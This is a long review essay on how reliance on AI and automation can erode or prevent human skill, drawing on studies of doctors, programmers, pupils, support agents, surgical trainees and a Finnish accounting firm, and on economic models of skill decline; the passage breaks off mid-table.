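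Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes how long people expect a problem to take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. Their participants were online volunteers who earned the same however many problems they solved and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty. A doctor looking for cancer has much stronger reasons to persist. The experiments also tested people immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts until the next day. But they show that unaided performance can drop quickly after people use AI, so a drop alone is poor evidence of lost skill.

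### A year with cancer specialists

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system as it introduced software that drafts radiation treatment plans. These plans have to deliver enough radiation to kill a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

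By the hospital's own measures, the software cut planning time by 15% and made the plans slightly better. But a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that they now sensed less often when a plan was bad. One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out the details of each plan, used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand. After seeing the software's version, she now often stopped at one or two.

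Some of this is reduced effort rather than lost skill. The dosimetrist described skipping her "usual tinkering", which suggests that she could still do it. Staff also became more careful when a case was unusual, and one senior doctor said he ignored the software's plan for a patient with difficult anatomy. People who can raise their standards when they see a reason still have the skill, though they may not always notice the reason.

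Other accounts sound more like deskilling. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software. They managed, but took longer than they used to, and one participant said they had "unlearned some optimizations". The exercise was informal, and the researchers had no matching test from before the software arrived, so they could not measure how much slower the dosimetrists had become.

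Nearly all the evidence in Ehsan and colleagues' study that workers' skills had declined comes from the workers' own accounts. They may have exaggerated the decline, since many worried that AI would replace them, or missed real losses, since people often misjudge their own performance. The researchers also changed the situation they were studying by adding a software feature that let staff see who had made earlier decisions and why.

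A few people had found their own ways to stay in practice. One made a plan without the software at least once a week. Another ran a weekly contest in which colleagues predicted the software's output before seeing it, and whoever guessed closest won a coffee.

### A trial that could tell them apart

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This would deal with the changes in patients and workload that make the Polish result so hard to interpret. But a doctor who loses skill during the AI period may carry the loss into the period without it. A safer design would assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, and would test both groups without AI before the year begins and every few months during it.

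Part of each test could use recorded examinations in which researchers already know where the adenomas are. Every doctor would then see the same cases, so a change in waiting lists could not affect the score. The trial would also need tests on real patients, because recordings do not test how well a doctor steers the camera or exposes the bowel wall.

The researchers would have to record how many unaided examinations each doctor does between tests. Without that number, they could not tell whether doctors who kept their skill had resisted the effects of AI or had just used it less. The tests are also practice, so frequent testing could preserve the skill whose loss the trial is meant to measure. At the end of the year, the AI group would stop using the software but keep taking the tests, which would show whether any loss was temporary.

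To separate skill from effort, the researchers could raise the stakes on some of the tests, for example by telling doctors that colleagues would review their recordings. If the AI group did worse on ordinary tests but caught up when they expected a review, they would still have the skill but have been using it less. If they stayed behind even when clearly trying their best, they would have lost some of that skill.

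Such a trial would need about 825 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. The real numbers would be higher, because these figures treat every examination as independent and each doctor would do many of them. The experienced doctors in Norway did just over 1,000 examinations in each phase, so their study had a good chance of detecting a loss as large as the Polish one but could easily have missed a loss of three percentage points.

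## How beginners miss skills they never practise

Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers look for never-skilling by comparing people who learned with software to people who learned without it. They have done this with programmers, school pupils and undergraduates. The results depend heavily on what the learners asked the software to do.

### Why routine work is also training

Before the bank had its program, a trainee might have spent a year copying figures from small firms' accounts into a standard form. The trainee saw several hundred sets of accounts this way, and a senior officer sent back any form that contained mistakes. A trainee who had to redo a form after counting an insurance payout as sales would look for such payouts in future. The bank never had to budget for this training, because it needed the forms anyway.

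If a program fills in the forms, the trainee stops learning from that task, and the output doesn't show it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary on AI and productivity, points out that a junior analyst's memo can look the same whether AI did much of the writing or the analyst struggled through it alone. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who had trouble explaining its reasoning.

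But some routine work, such as typing numbers into boxes, teaches very little. The trainee learned about debt by reading the accounts, and a program that did only the typing could leave more time for that.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

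The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. All of them finished within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time.

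The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers working without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those programmers learned. If so, people who used the assistant missed the practice they would need to check its work.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

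| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
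| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

On these figures, the 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny, so the results are only weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning.

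The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would have lasted. Shen and Tamkin did not test AI agents, but they expect a greater loss with them because people don't have to think about what to ask at each step. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for similar changes outside the laboratory. It finds that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI help, though its tests do not establish that AI caused the change.

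### School pupils learning mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then everyone sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only books and notes. Others had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, or a guided tutor built on the same model that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had given the tutor the solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes.

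| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only a textbook, a difference of about five marks out of 100. Despite their much higher practice scores, pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same in the exam as the textbook group.

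Bastani and colleagues think pupils probably learned less because they copied the chatbot's answers and skipped the practice, rather than because it taught them wrong methods. The chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when asked directly, but they found no clear sign that pupils did worse in the exam on the types of problem where its reasoning had been faulty. Pupils who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better than they had.

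This result applies only partly to work. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it shows that pupils missed that day's lesson, not that they became permanently worse at mathematics. An employee meets the same kinds of problem for months and so has more chances to learn. But the exam counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a reason to learn that many employees lack, since managers usually see only the finished work. The tutor would also be hard to reproduce in an office, because nobody can load it with the answers to next week's cases.

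AI can also improve learning, even without special safeguards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, from a baseline of 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote unaided were clearer and more relevant. Students who used AI to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it draft their essays wrote better ones on the first day but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

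This result may differ from the Turkish one because the AI took over a different part of the work. Pupils who copied an answer skipped the step that the exam tested. The undergraduates spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which would help on a test of knowledge. They also expected to be tested, as did Shen and Tamkin's programmers, 21 of whom asked the assistant to explain something. People who have a deadline and expect no test may ask for fewer explanations.

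### Customer-support agents during outages

Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered a software company's customers by chat. An AI assistant suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

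The new agents seem to have learned something from the assistant, rather than just reading out somebody else's expertise. The assistant occasionally broke down for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers see how agents managed alone. Agents who lost it after one month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were faster even without suggestions. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

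The outage evidence is weaker than the main result. Outages were rare and did not occur at random, and the data show only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Chats also shortened by more during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%). It is implausible that the assistant helped more when it was off, so agents were probably handling different kinds of chat during outages, which may account for some of the apparent learning.

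By contrast, Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants could do data science with AI but lost the ability when it was gone, which led Wiles and colleagues to compare AI to an "exoskeleton". Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests why customer support might differ from schoolwork. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use that in the next chat, while a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the bank's trainees are poorly placed to learn, because they may wait years to find out whether a loan was sound.

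### Surgical trainees and the robot

In all these studies, the beginner was still doing the job. New technology can also leave the beginner with nothing to do, as Matt Beane found when he studied surgeons. *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines two years of observation at five sites with interviews about training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

Traditional open surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs a trainee and the trainee gets to operate. With a surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and controls all the instruments alone. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane said that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice" as a result. They mostly watched from a second console or held a tool that cleared away smoke and fluid. When they did operate, surgeons constantly corrected them in front of everyone and kept taking back control.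 Many finished their training licensed to use the robot but without crucial skills.

A minority of surgical trainees became competent through what Beane calls shadow learning, which bent the rules of their training. They specialised in robotic surgery early and neglected general training. They also practised on simulators, studied videos of operations, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals tolerated this. These trainees tended to be too specialised, and there were too few of them to meet demand.

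With the robot, the experienced surgeon got as much practice as ever but no longer needed a trainee's help, and the hospital had no other way of giving trainees enough practice. The robot made no decisions, so the trainees were not deferring to software. A loan officer who once needed a trainee to collect records could also stop needing one after the bank installs its program. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Problem Solving*, Beane argues that in other workplaces too, "intelligent machines" often move trainees away from chances to learn and experts away from the action.

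### Fewer entry-level jobs

An employer that no longer needs a trainee's help may stop hiring trainees. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined US payroll records up to September 2025 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. *AI is hitting entry-level jobs hardest, Stanford study finds* (2026) reproduces charts from an August 2026 update, which also show heavy declines where AI automates the work but mixed results where it assists people.

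Brookings describes a study of 280,000 firms by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, in which firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with other firms, rather than dismissing people, while their senior employment hardly changed. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Companies Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* reported that over the past year US employers had advertised more jobs for experienced workers and fewer for newcomers. Most firms still plan to recruit beginners, according to Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026). But each of them could be recruiting fewer.

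AI is probably responsible for part of the decline, but these studies do not establish how much. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the main alternative explanation, that companies hired too many people after the pandemic and have been correcting for it since. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, and their result held when they left out technology companies. This makes general overhiring a less likely explanation, but a firm may have overhired young programmers in particular. Firms that adopt AI could also have already been planning to hire fewer juniors.

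Payroll records also do not measure what the beginners who still have jobs learn. A profession that takes on 84 trainees instead of 100 and trains them well may have more experts in fifteen years than one that takes on all 100 but gives software the tasks they would have practised on.

### Skills built before AI

Brookings combines the findings on learning and hiring into a forecast. It argues that today's productivity gains come largely from people who developed their judgement before AI existed and can therefore tell when a confident answer is wrong. They developed it by working through hard cases unaided and being corrected. As they retire, firms will look for successors among people who had less of that practice or were never hired. Part of today's gains would then be offset by lower productivity later. One firm cannot easily prevent this, because there will be no experienced people to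 recruit if its competitors also stop training juniors.

The customer-support study seems to contradict this, since beginners gained the most from the assistant. Brookings replies that support work mainly involves finding answers that somebody already knows, while expertise is most needed when nobody knows the answer. The assistant did learn from the firm's best agents, and following its suggestions slightly lowered the quality of those agents' own chats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that if top agents contribute fewer original solutions, future versions of the assistant may be worse at new problems.

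Brookings is less convincing about how people use AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 57% of the students with access to AI used an ordinary chatbot to explain concepts, and 31% used it to draft text. The Brookings author, a university professor, sees students asking for answers and doubts that AI tutoring happens on any serious scale. None of the studies that Brookings cites follows beginners long enough to show that they become worse experts, so its picture of the 2040s extrapolates from short experiments and hiring figures.

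The forecast also depends on organisations still needing human judgement for unfamiliar problems in twenty years. If AI agents can handle such problems reliably by then, a shortage of senior programmers would do less harm than Brookings expects. But firms have to decide now whether to train the people they would need if AI agents can't, because the training takes ten or fifteen years.

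## How a whole organisation loses the ability to do without its software

If one loan officer forgets how to read a balance sheet, the bank can pass the file to a colleague. The bank has a bigger problem if the whole team has forgotten or the only person who remembers resigns. Something close to both happened at the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied.

### An accounting firm without its software

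The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies that own large numbers of buildings and machines. Its accountants have to record how these fixed assets lose value over time (depreciation). This is complicated in Finland, where the firm operates, because accounting rules and tax rules can give different figures. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but deducts 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. The machine's remaining value in the accounts is then €15,000 higher than its value for tax after one year, and €23,750 higher after two. Someone has to record this difference for every asset every year, or the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

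In 2008 the firm bought software built for this job. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, recorded the differences and filled in a copy of the tax form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Its reports included answers to questions the tax agency was likely to ask. The program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, according to Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* The accountants had found the manual work slow and unpleasant, and were delighted with the software.

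In 2015 senior managers replaced this program and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system, because they wanted one standard platform. They did not realise how much the old program did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The first report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes how the accountants asked for extra features but could not say exactly which ones they needed. One accountant recalled that the planners had left out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences.

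Nobody recorded the differences by hand either, because the accountants did not know anyone had to. Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

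The case combines deskilling with never-skilling. One accountant, whom the researchers call Sue, had extensive experience with fixed assets but now felt unsure how to do the work. Another, Amy, had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned to do it by hand.

Relearning took until at least mid-2017. The accountants studied tax law and the old program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. They could still open the old program to look at past clients' records, so they worked backwards from its figures to find out how it had calculated them. Managers ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. Sue, who had previously done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change.

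### Four feedback loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern from systems theory called "shifting the burden". For example, someone who drinks coffee to make up for too little sleep feels better straight away, so they have less reason to go to bed earlier, and they come to need more coffee. Their model of the accounting firm has four loops.

In one feedback loop, a difficult task gives people a reason to work carefully, which builds their skill and makes the task easier, but this takes a long time.

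In another loop, the firm relieves the same difficulty immediately by giving the task to software. This does no harm by itself, and a firm can use both loops. For example, its accountants could let the program calculate the figures and use the time saved to study the results.

In the third loop, relying on the software makes workers complacent, and they work less carefully in three ways:

- **They lose track of what the software is doing.** The accountants could press a key to see how the program had reached a figure, but they rarely did.
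- **They stop keeping their knowledge up to date.** Amy often tuned out during training on new tax rules, because the vendor would build the changes into the program anyway.
- **They stop checking the output.** The accountants sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers that the program suggested.

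Their skills then fade, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the software harder to give up.

The fourth loop involves managers. The software freed accountants for other work, which improved the firm's performance, so managers saw no reason to insist that accountants maintain a skill that seemed unnecessary. They required only one accountant to attend outside training and pass the knowledge on. They encouraged the others to attend, but never tested them. The one trained accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

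The third loop probably has little effect while the software is running. The accountants were not doing the task, so they could not feel it getting harder and this gave them no new reason to rely on the program. The difficulty became a problem when the firm tried to work without the program. The managers' loop can do damage earlier, because managers can see this year's results improve and use that to justify cutting next year's training.

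The program's explanations did not prevent any of this and may have contributed to it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that accountants felt safer relying on the program because they knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

### Why nobody noticed

The firm could see only the accountants' output, which was excellent. Before 2008, the tax agency had often questioned them about errors and unclear entries. With the software, these questions almost stopped, and the auditors had no complaints either. An accountant would have submitted the same tax form whether or not they understood it.

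The accountants could not have given much warning, because they had forgotten that some of the steps existed, or had never known. Amy said that "you give up thinking about things for yourself" when the software has already worked out the answer.

The head of the unit, an expert in fixed assets, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report. The answer surprised her, but she could have discovered the team's dependence on the software years earlier by giving them one client's assets and a blank spreadsheet.

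### Was the software still worth having?

The accounting manager who led the team told the researchers that the period after the change was "excruciating" and that he could never undervalue know-how. He saw some good in having to understand the work again, but said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the right choice. According to Rinta-Kahila's later article, he still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard.

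He may well be right. The firm had seven years of accurate reports and saved labour, then about two years of difficult relearning, and the researchers do not quantify either. If the firm had kept the program, losing the skill might have done it very little harm. Asking the vendor for a full list of the program's functions before switching it off might also have prevented the worst of the trouble.

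### How far one firm can be a guide

The researchers interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. They discovered the loss by chance during a broader study of automation, after things had gone wrong. The case is good evidence that an organisation can lose a skill this way, but it cannot show how often this happens. Nobody had tested the accountants before or while the firm used the software, so the size of the loss is unknown. Some of the interviews took place in 2020, five years after the change. The two papers also differ on how long the firm had used the software, which was over a decade according to the 2018 paper and seven years according to the 2023 paper.

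In 2022 and 2023 the researchers showed their model to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. This makes the model more plausible but does not test it. The 2018 paper also cites contrary findings. One study found no deskilling among employees who used a company-wide business system, and another found that users knew less about the task but more about the software, which partly made up for the loss. As the 2018 paper suggests, a stronger test would compare several firms that had used the same program, including some that had since given it up.

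### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers had predicted this kind of loss long before. In the 1980s, large accounting firms promoted "expert systems", programs that contained specialists' knowledge, but had nearly abandoned them a decade later. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict how such programs affect their users.

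Four of the theory's eight propositions predict when people will rely on a program. They predict that beginners rely on it more than people with some experience, and that experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, they know the program well, and it approaches the problem as they would.

Two more propositions concern the quality of decisions. When a program has far more expertise than its user, the risk of a bad decision rises, because the user may enter the wrong information and cannot tell whether the answer is reasonable. An expert using an equally expert program should decide better than before, as long as the decision draws on both. The last two propositions predict that, over the long term, auditors who keep using such a program will lose skill, and a profession that uses such programs widely will add to its knowledge more slowly.

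The best-known test of the prediction about lost skill is in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008). The researchers asked auditors from three international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their usual software. Auditors whose firms' software gave them less guidance listed more of the relevant risks. But the firms also select and train their auditors differently, and a comparison of three firms cannot separate the effects of selection and training from the effect of the software. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

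*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reviews other tests. In one, management accountants learned a subject using either a searchable computer system or printed material. Those with the computer did better on projects along the way, but several weeks later, without any materials, they remembered less and performed worse. In another, people used a program to look for weaknesses in a company's financial controls. Those whose program led them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses it had not mentioned. In a third, which supports the more hopeful part of the theory, a program for insolvency specialists reduced bias in experts' decisions but increased it in novices' decisions.

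Sutton and colleagues conclude that the theory has held up well, but two of the three researchers created it. They also count the Finnish accounting firm as evidence for the theory, so the theory and the case do not independently support each other. They admit that the prediction about whole professions is very difficult to test, since it is unclear how anyone would recognise that a field had stopped advancing.

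One of the reviewed studies suggests that asking staff about their own skills would not have helped the accounting firm. Junior auditors who used highly prescriptive software thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because they found the tasks so easy. More experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could manage without it. In *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), audit firms said they were ready for such risks, partly through controlled use of AI and extra training for new auditors. The accounting firm also had a training policy but did not enforce it.

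### What an organisation loses besides individual skill

If Sue alone had forgotten how to handle fixed assets, a colleague could have taught her. But the whole team was out of practice and its one trained member had left, so the firm had to find teachers elsewhere. Luckily, the vendor's consultants still understood the work and the chamber of commerce ran courses on it. If every accounting firm in the country had relied on the same program for thirty years, few people might have been left to teach those courses.

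Written instructions can also stop matching the work. For instance, a bank's lending manual might tell officers to assess three years of an applicant's financial statements, although the bank no longer collects them and its program has long used live data from applicants' bank accounts. Nobody would notice until the program failed and an officer tried to follow the manual. To prevent this, someone would have to do the job from the manual now and then.

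Managers may also lose the ability to judge the work. The head of the accounting unit was alarmed by her staff's answer because she was highly skilled at the work herself. A successor who had only used the software might have accepted the answer. Such a manager would also struggle to tell a good job candidate from a bad one, or to decide which functions a new program needs. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that the vendor gains bargaining power. A firm that depends on its vendor for both a program and knowledge of what the program does cannot easily refuse a price rise.

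An organisation can lose its overall understanding even if everyone stays competent. Sutton and colleagues point out that firms increasingly divide complex tasks between many people and programs, so no one learns how the parts fit together. One loan officer might know how to check an applicant's identity and another how to value a shop, while only the program combines their results into a decision.

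### What executives and Ford reported in 2026

More recent evidence covers more organisations but is much weaker. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Junior staff were developing more slowly according to 53% of the executives, and a third said mentoring and knowledge sharing had declined. Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or specific projects to deal with the problem.

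These figures are opinions, and their source, the Boston Consulting Group, has a commercial interest because it sells advice on AI and on managing staff. Even if the 70 executives were a random sample, the true share of executives who see deskilling could be from about 38% to 62%. Executives may also misjudge whether their staff are losing skills. The accounting firm's managers would presumably have reported no problem in 2014, while executives who have read a lot about deskilling may see it where there is none.

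In June 2026 Ford said it had relied too heavily on AI to improve the quality of its cars. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that the company had taken on 350 veteran engineers over three years, some former employees and others from its suppliers. They train junior staff, review designs every week and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Only some of the engineers were returning to Ford, although many headlines said it had "rehired" them. In a statement published by Motor1, Ford said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent".

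Ford's problem was different from the accounting firm's. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that many experienced engineers left before the company had preserved what they knew, so its AI tools lacked that knowledge too. Ford had lost people who could teach its junior staff and its software, but there is no sign that using AI made its engineers forget how to design cars.

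Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new-car quality, and credits a culture change that emphasises human workers. But it was also using AI cameras to inspect parts in 33 plants and calls AI very important to the improvement, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the gain came from the veterans. Ford still expected recalls to cost more than $1 billion in 2026, although it says these costs lag behind improvements in quality.

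## Economic models of when firms let skill decline

Managers at the Finnish accounting firm let their staff's skill lapse without realising it. Several economic models describe what a manager who foresaw the loss would do. In most of them, even a well-informed firm lets some skill decline, either because that is the best use of its money or because someone else bears the cost.

### Trading skill for output

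Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose use of AI raises output at once and erodes skill slowly. The worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

and skill changes at the yearly rate

κ(S̄(1 − u) − S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| u | How much the worker uses AI, from 0 (never) to 1 (for everything) | Chosen by the worker or manager |
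| S | The worker's current skill | Starts at 1 |
| S̄ | The skill the worker reaches with full practice | 1 |
| α | What AI adds whatever the worker's skill | 1 |
| β | How much AI's contribution depends on the worker's skill | 1 |
| γ | How quickly the gains shrink as AI use rises | 1 |
| κ | How fast skill is gained or lost | 0.3 |

In the output formula, the term (1 − u)S is output from unaided work, and the rest is output from work with AI. Skill S moves towards S̄(1 − u) over time, where S̄ is the person's potential skill and u is the share of work they hand to AI. Someone who hands over a quarter of their work therefore eventually has three-quarters of their potential skill.

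When β is 1, skill is worth as much in AI-assisted work as in unaided work, and output simplifies to S + αu − γu². Using slightly more AI then raises today's output by α − 2γu per unit of use. It also reduces skill at the rate κS̄, and each lost unit of skill costs 1/(δ + κ) in future output. Here δ is the discount rate, which measures impatience. At a rate of 0.1, output a year from now counts for about a tenth less than output today. The best level of use is where the gain equals the cost:

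u = (α − κS̄/(δ + κ)) / 2γ

Caosun and Aral use a rate of 0.1 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay about three years. With the values in the table, the worker and the manager make different choices.

| | No AI | Worker chooses (rate 0.1) | Manager chooses (rate 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.262 |
| Output just after adoption | 1 | 1.109 | 1.193 |
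| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.738 |
| Total value at the worker's rate | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The patient worker eventually produces 1.6% less than before using AI. Using it is still a good choice, because output first stays above its old level for almost seven years, and those gains outweigh the later loss. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. A warning about skill decay would not change the decision, because the worker has already taken the decay into account.

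### The augmentation trap

The manager's choice is different because it leaves the worker worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. After three years, when the manager expects to leave, output is about 1.04, still above its old level. It falls below the old level about a year and a half later, and the worker is left with reduced skill from then on.

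In this model, a worker who chooses how much AI to use never falls into the trap, because the worker can choose not to use it. In this example, a manager causes the trap only if the manager's discount rate exceeds 0.30, unless the worker values skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to get another job. In that case, even a patient manager can cause it. If the manager has the same discount rate as the worker, 0.1, and sets AI use at 0.125, the worker loses overall once each unit of skill is worth more than about a sixth as much outside the job as in it.

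The loss in the example is small, at 0.3% of the value without AI, and it would disappear if α were above 1.024 instead of 1. With everything else unchanged, the largest loss for any α is about 1.9%, which occurs when α is 0.75. At that value, the worker would not choose to use AI at all. A more useful tool also removes the long-run loss for a patient worker. When α is above 1.25, output settles above its level before AI, even though skill falls further.

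Workers' skill levels can also diverge permanently when β is well below 1. AI then helps weak workers more than strong ones, so weak workers use it more, lose skill and need it even more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, potential skill is 5 and the dividing line is about 1.67. Someone who starts at 1.6 eventually loses all skill, while a colleague who starts at 1.8 reaches 5. The line is higher when the manager is more impatient, so a small difference in incentives can determine whether a junior employee gains or loses skill. This divergence happens only for some combinations of parameter values, and otherwise everyone converges on the same level.

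Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model skill as changing by chance instead of smoothly. In an example with illustrative numbers, a low-skilled worker earns 15 by giving a training task to AI and 10 by doing it by hand, but doing it by hand brings a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. Doing the training task by hand is the better choice over time, although the worker should still give AI the repetitive tasks that teach little.

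### When a better tool lowers output

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find a similar long-run loss from declining skill. They also show that a more capable AI can reduce output when skill stays the same, because people put in less effort before they know whether the AI has worked.

Suppose a task takes ten units of work. An AI does four of them, but one time in five it fails and does none. If a worker does the other six, all ten units get done four times in five and only six get done otherwise, for an average of 9.2. If a better version of the AI does eight units but fails just as often, the worker may do only two, since any extra work would be wasted four times in five. Average output then falls to 8.4 units.

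In Aouad and colleagues' model, whether output falls this way depends on how sharply the value of additional work declines. Workers can again split into high-skilled and low-skilled groups when the model includes both unreliable AI and changing skill, and people differ in how well they handle the AI's failures. Neither model shows how common such splits are.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

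Caosun and Aral's AI never breaks down. Gan and Gan study an organisation whose automated checker sometimes does, leaving people to find errors alone. They measure people's ability with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard index from research on detection:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good items wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. The second term is needed because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging everything. A reviewer who flags half the bad files and half the good ones has a d′ of 0, because they cannot tell the two apart.

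Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of good files, with or without the checker. Alone they catch 50% of errors, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With the checker they catch 91.1%, which gives a d′ of 2.993. When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add, so the checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25 to the squared total.

Gan and Gan then simulate three organisations with different checkers. Each organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for and bears the full harm from missed errors.

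| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
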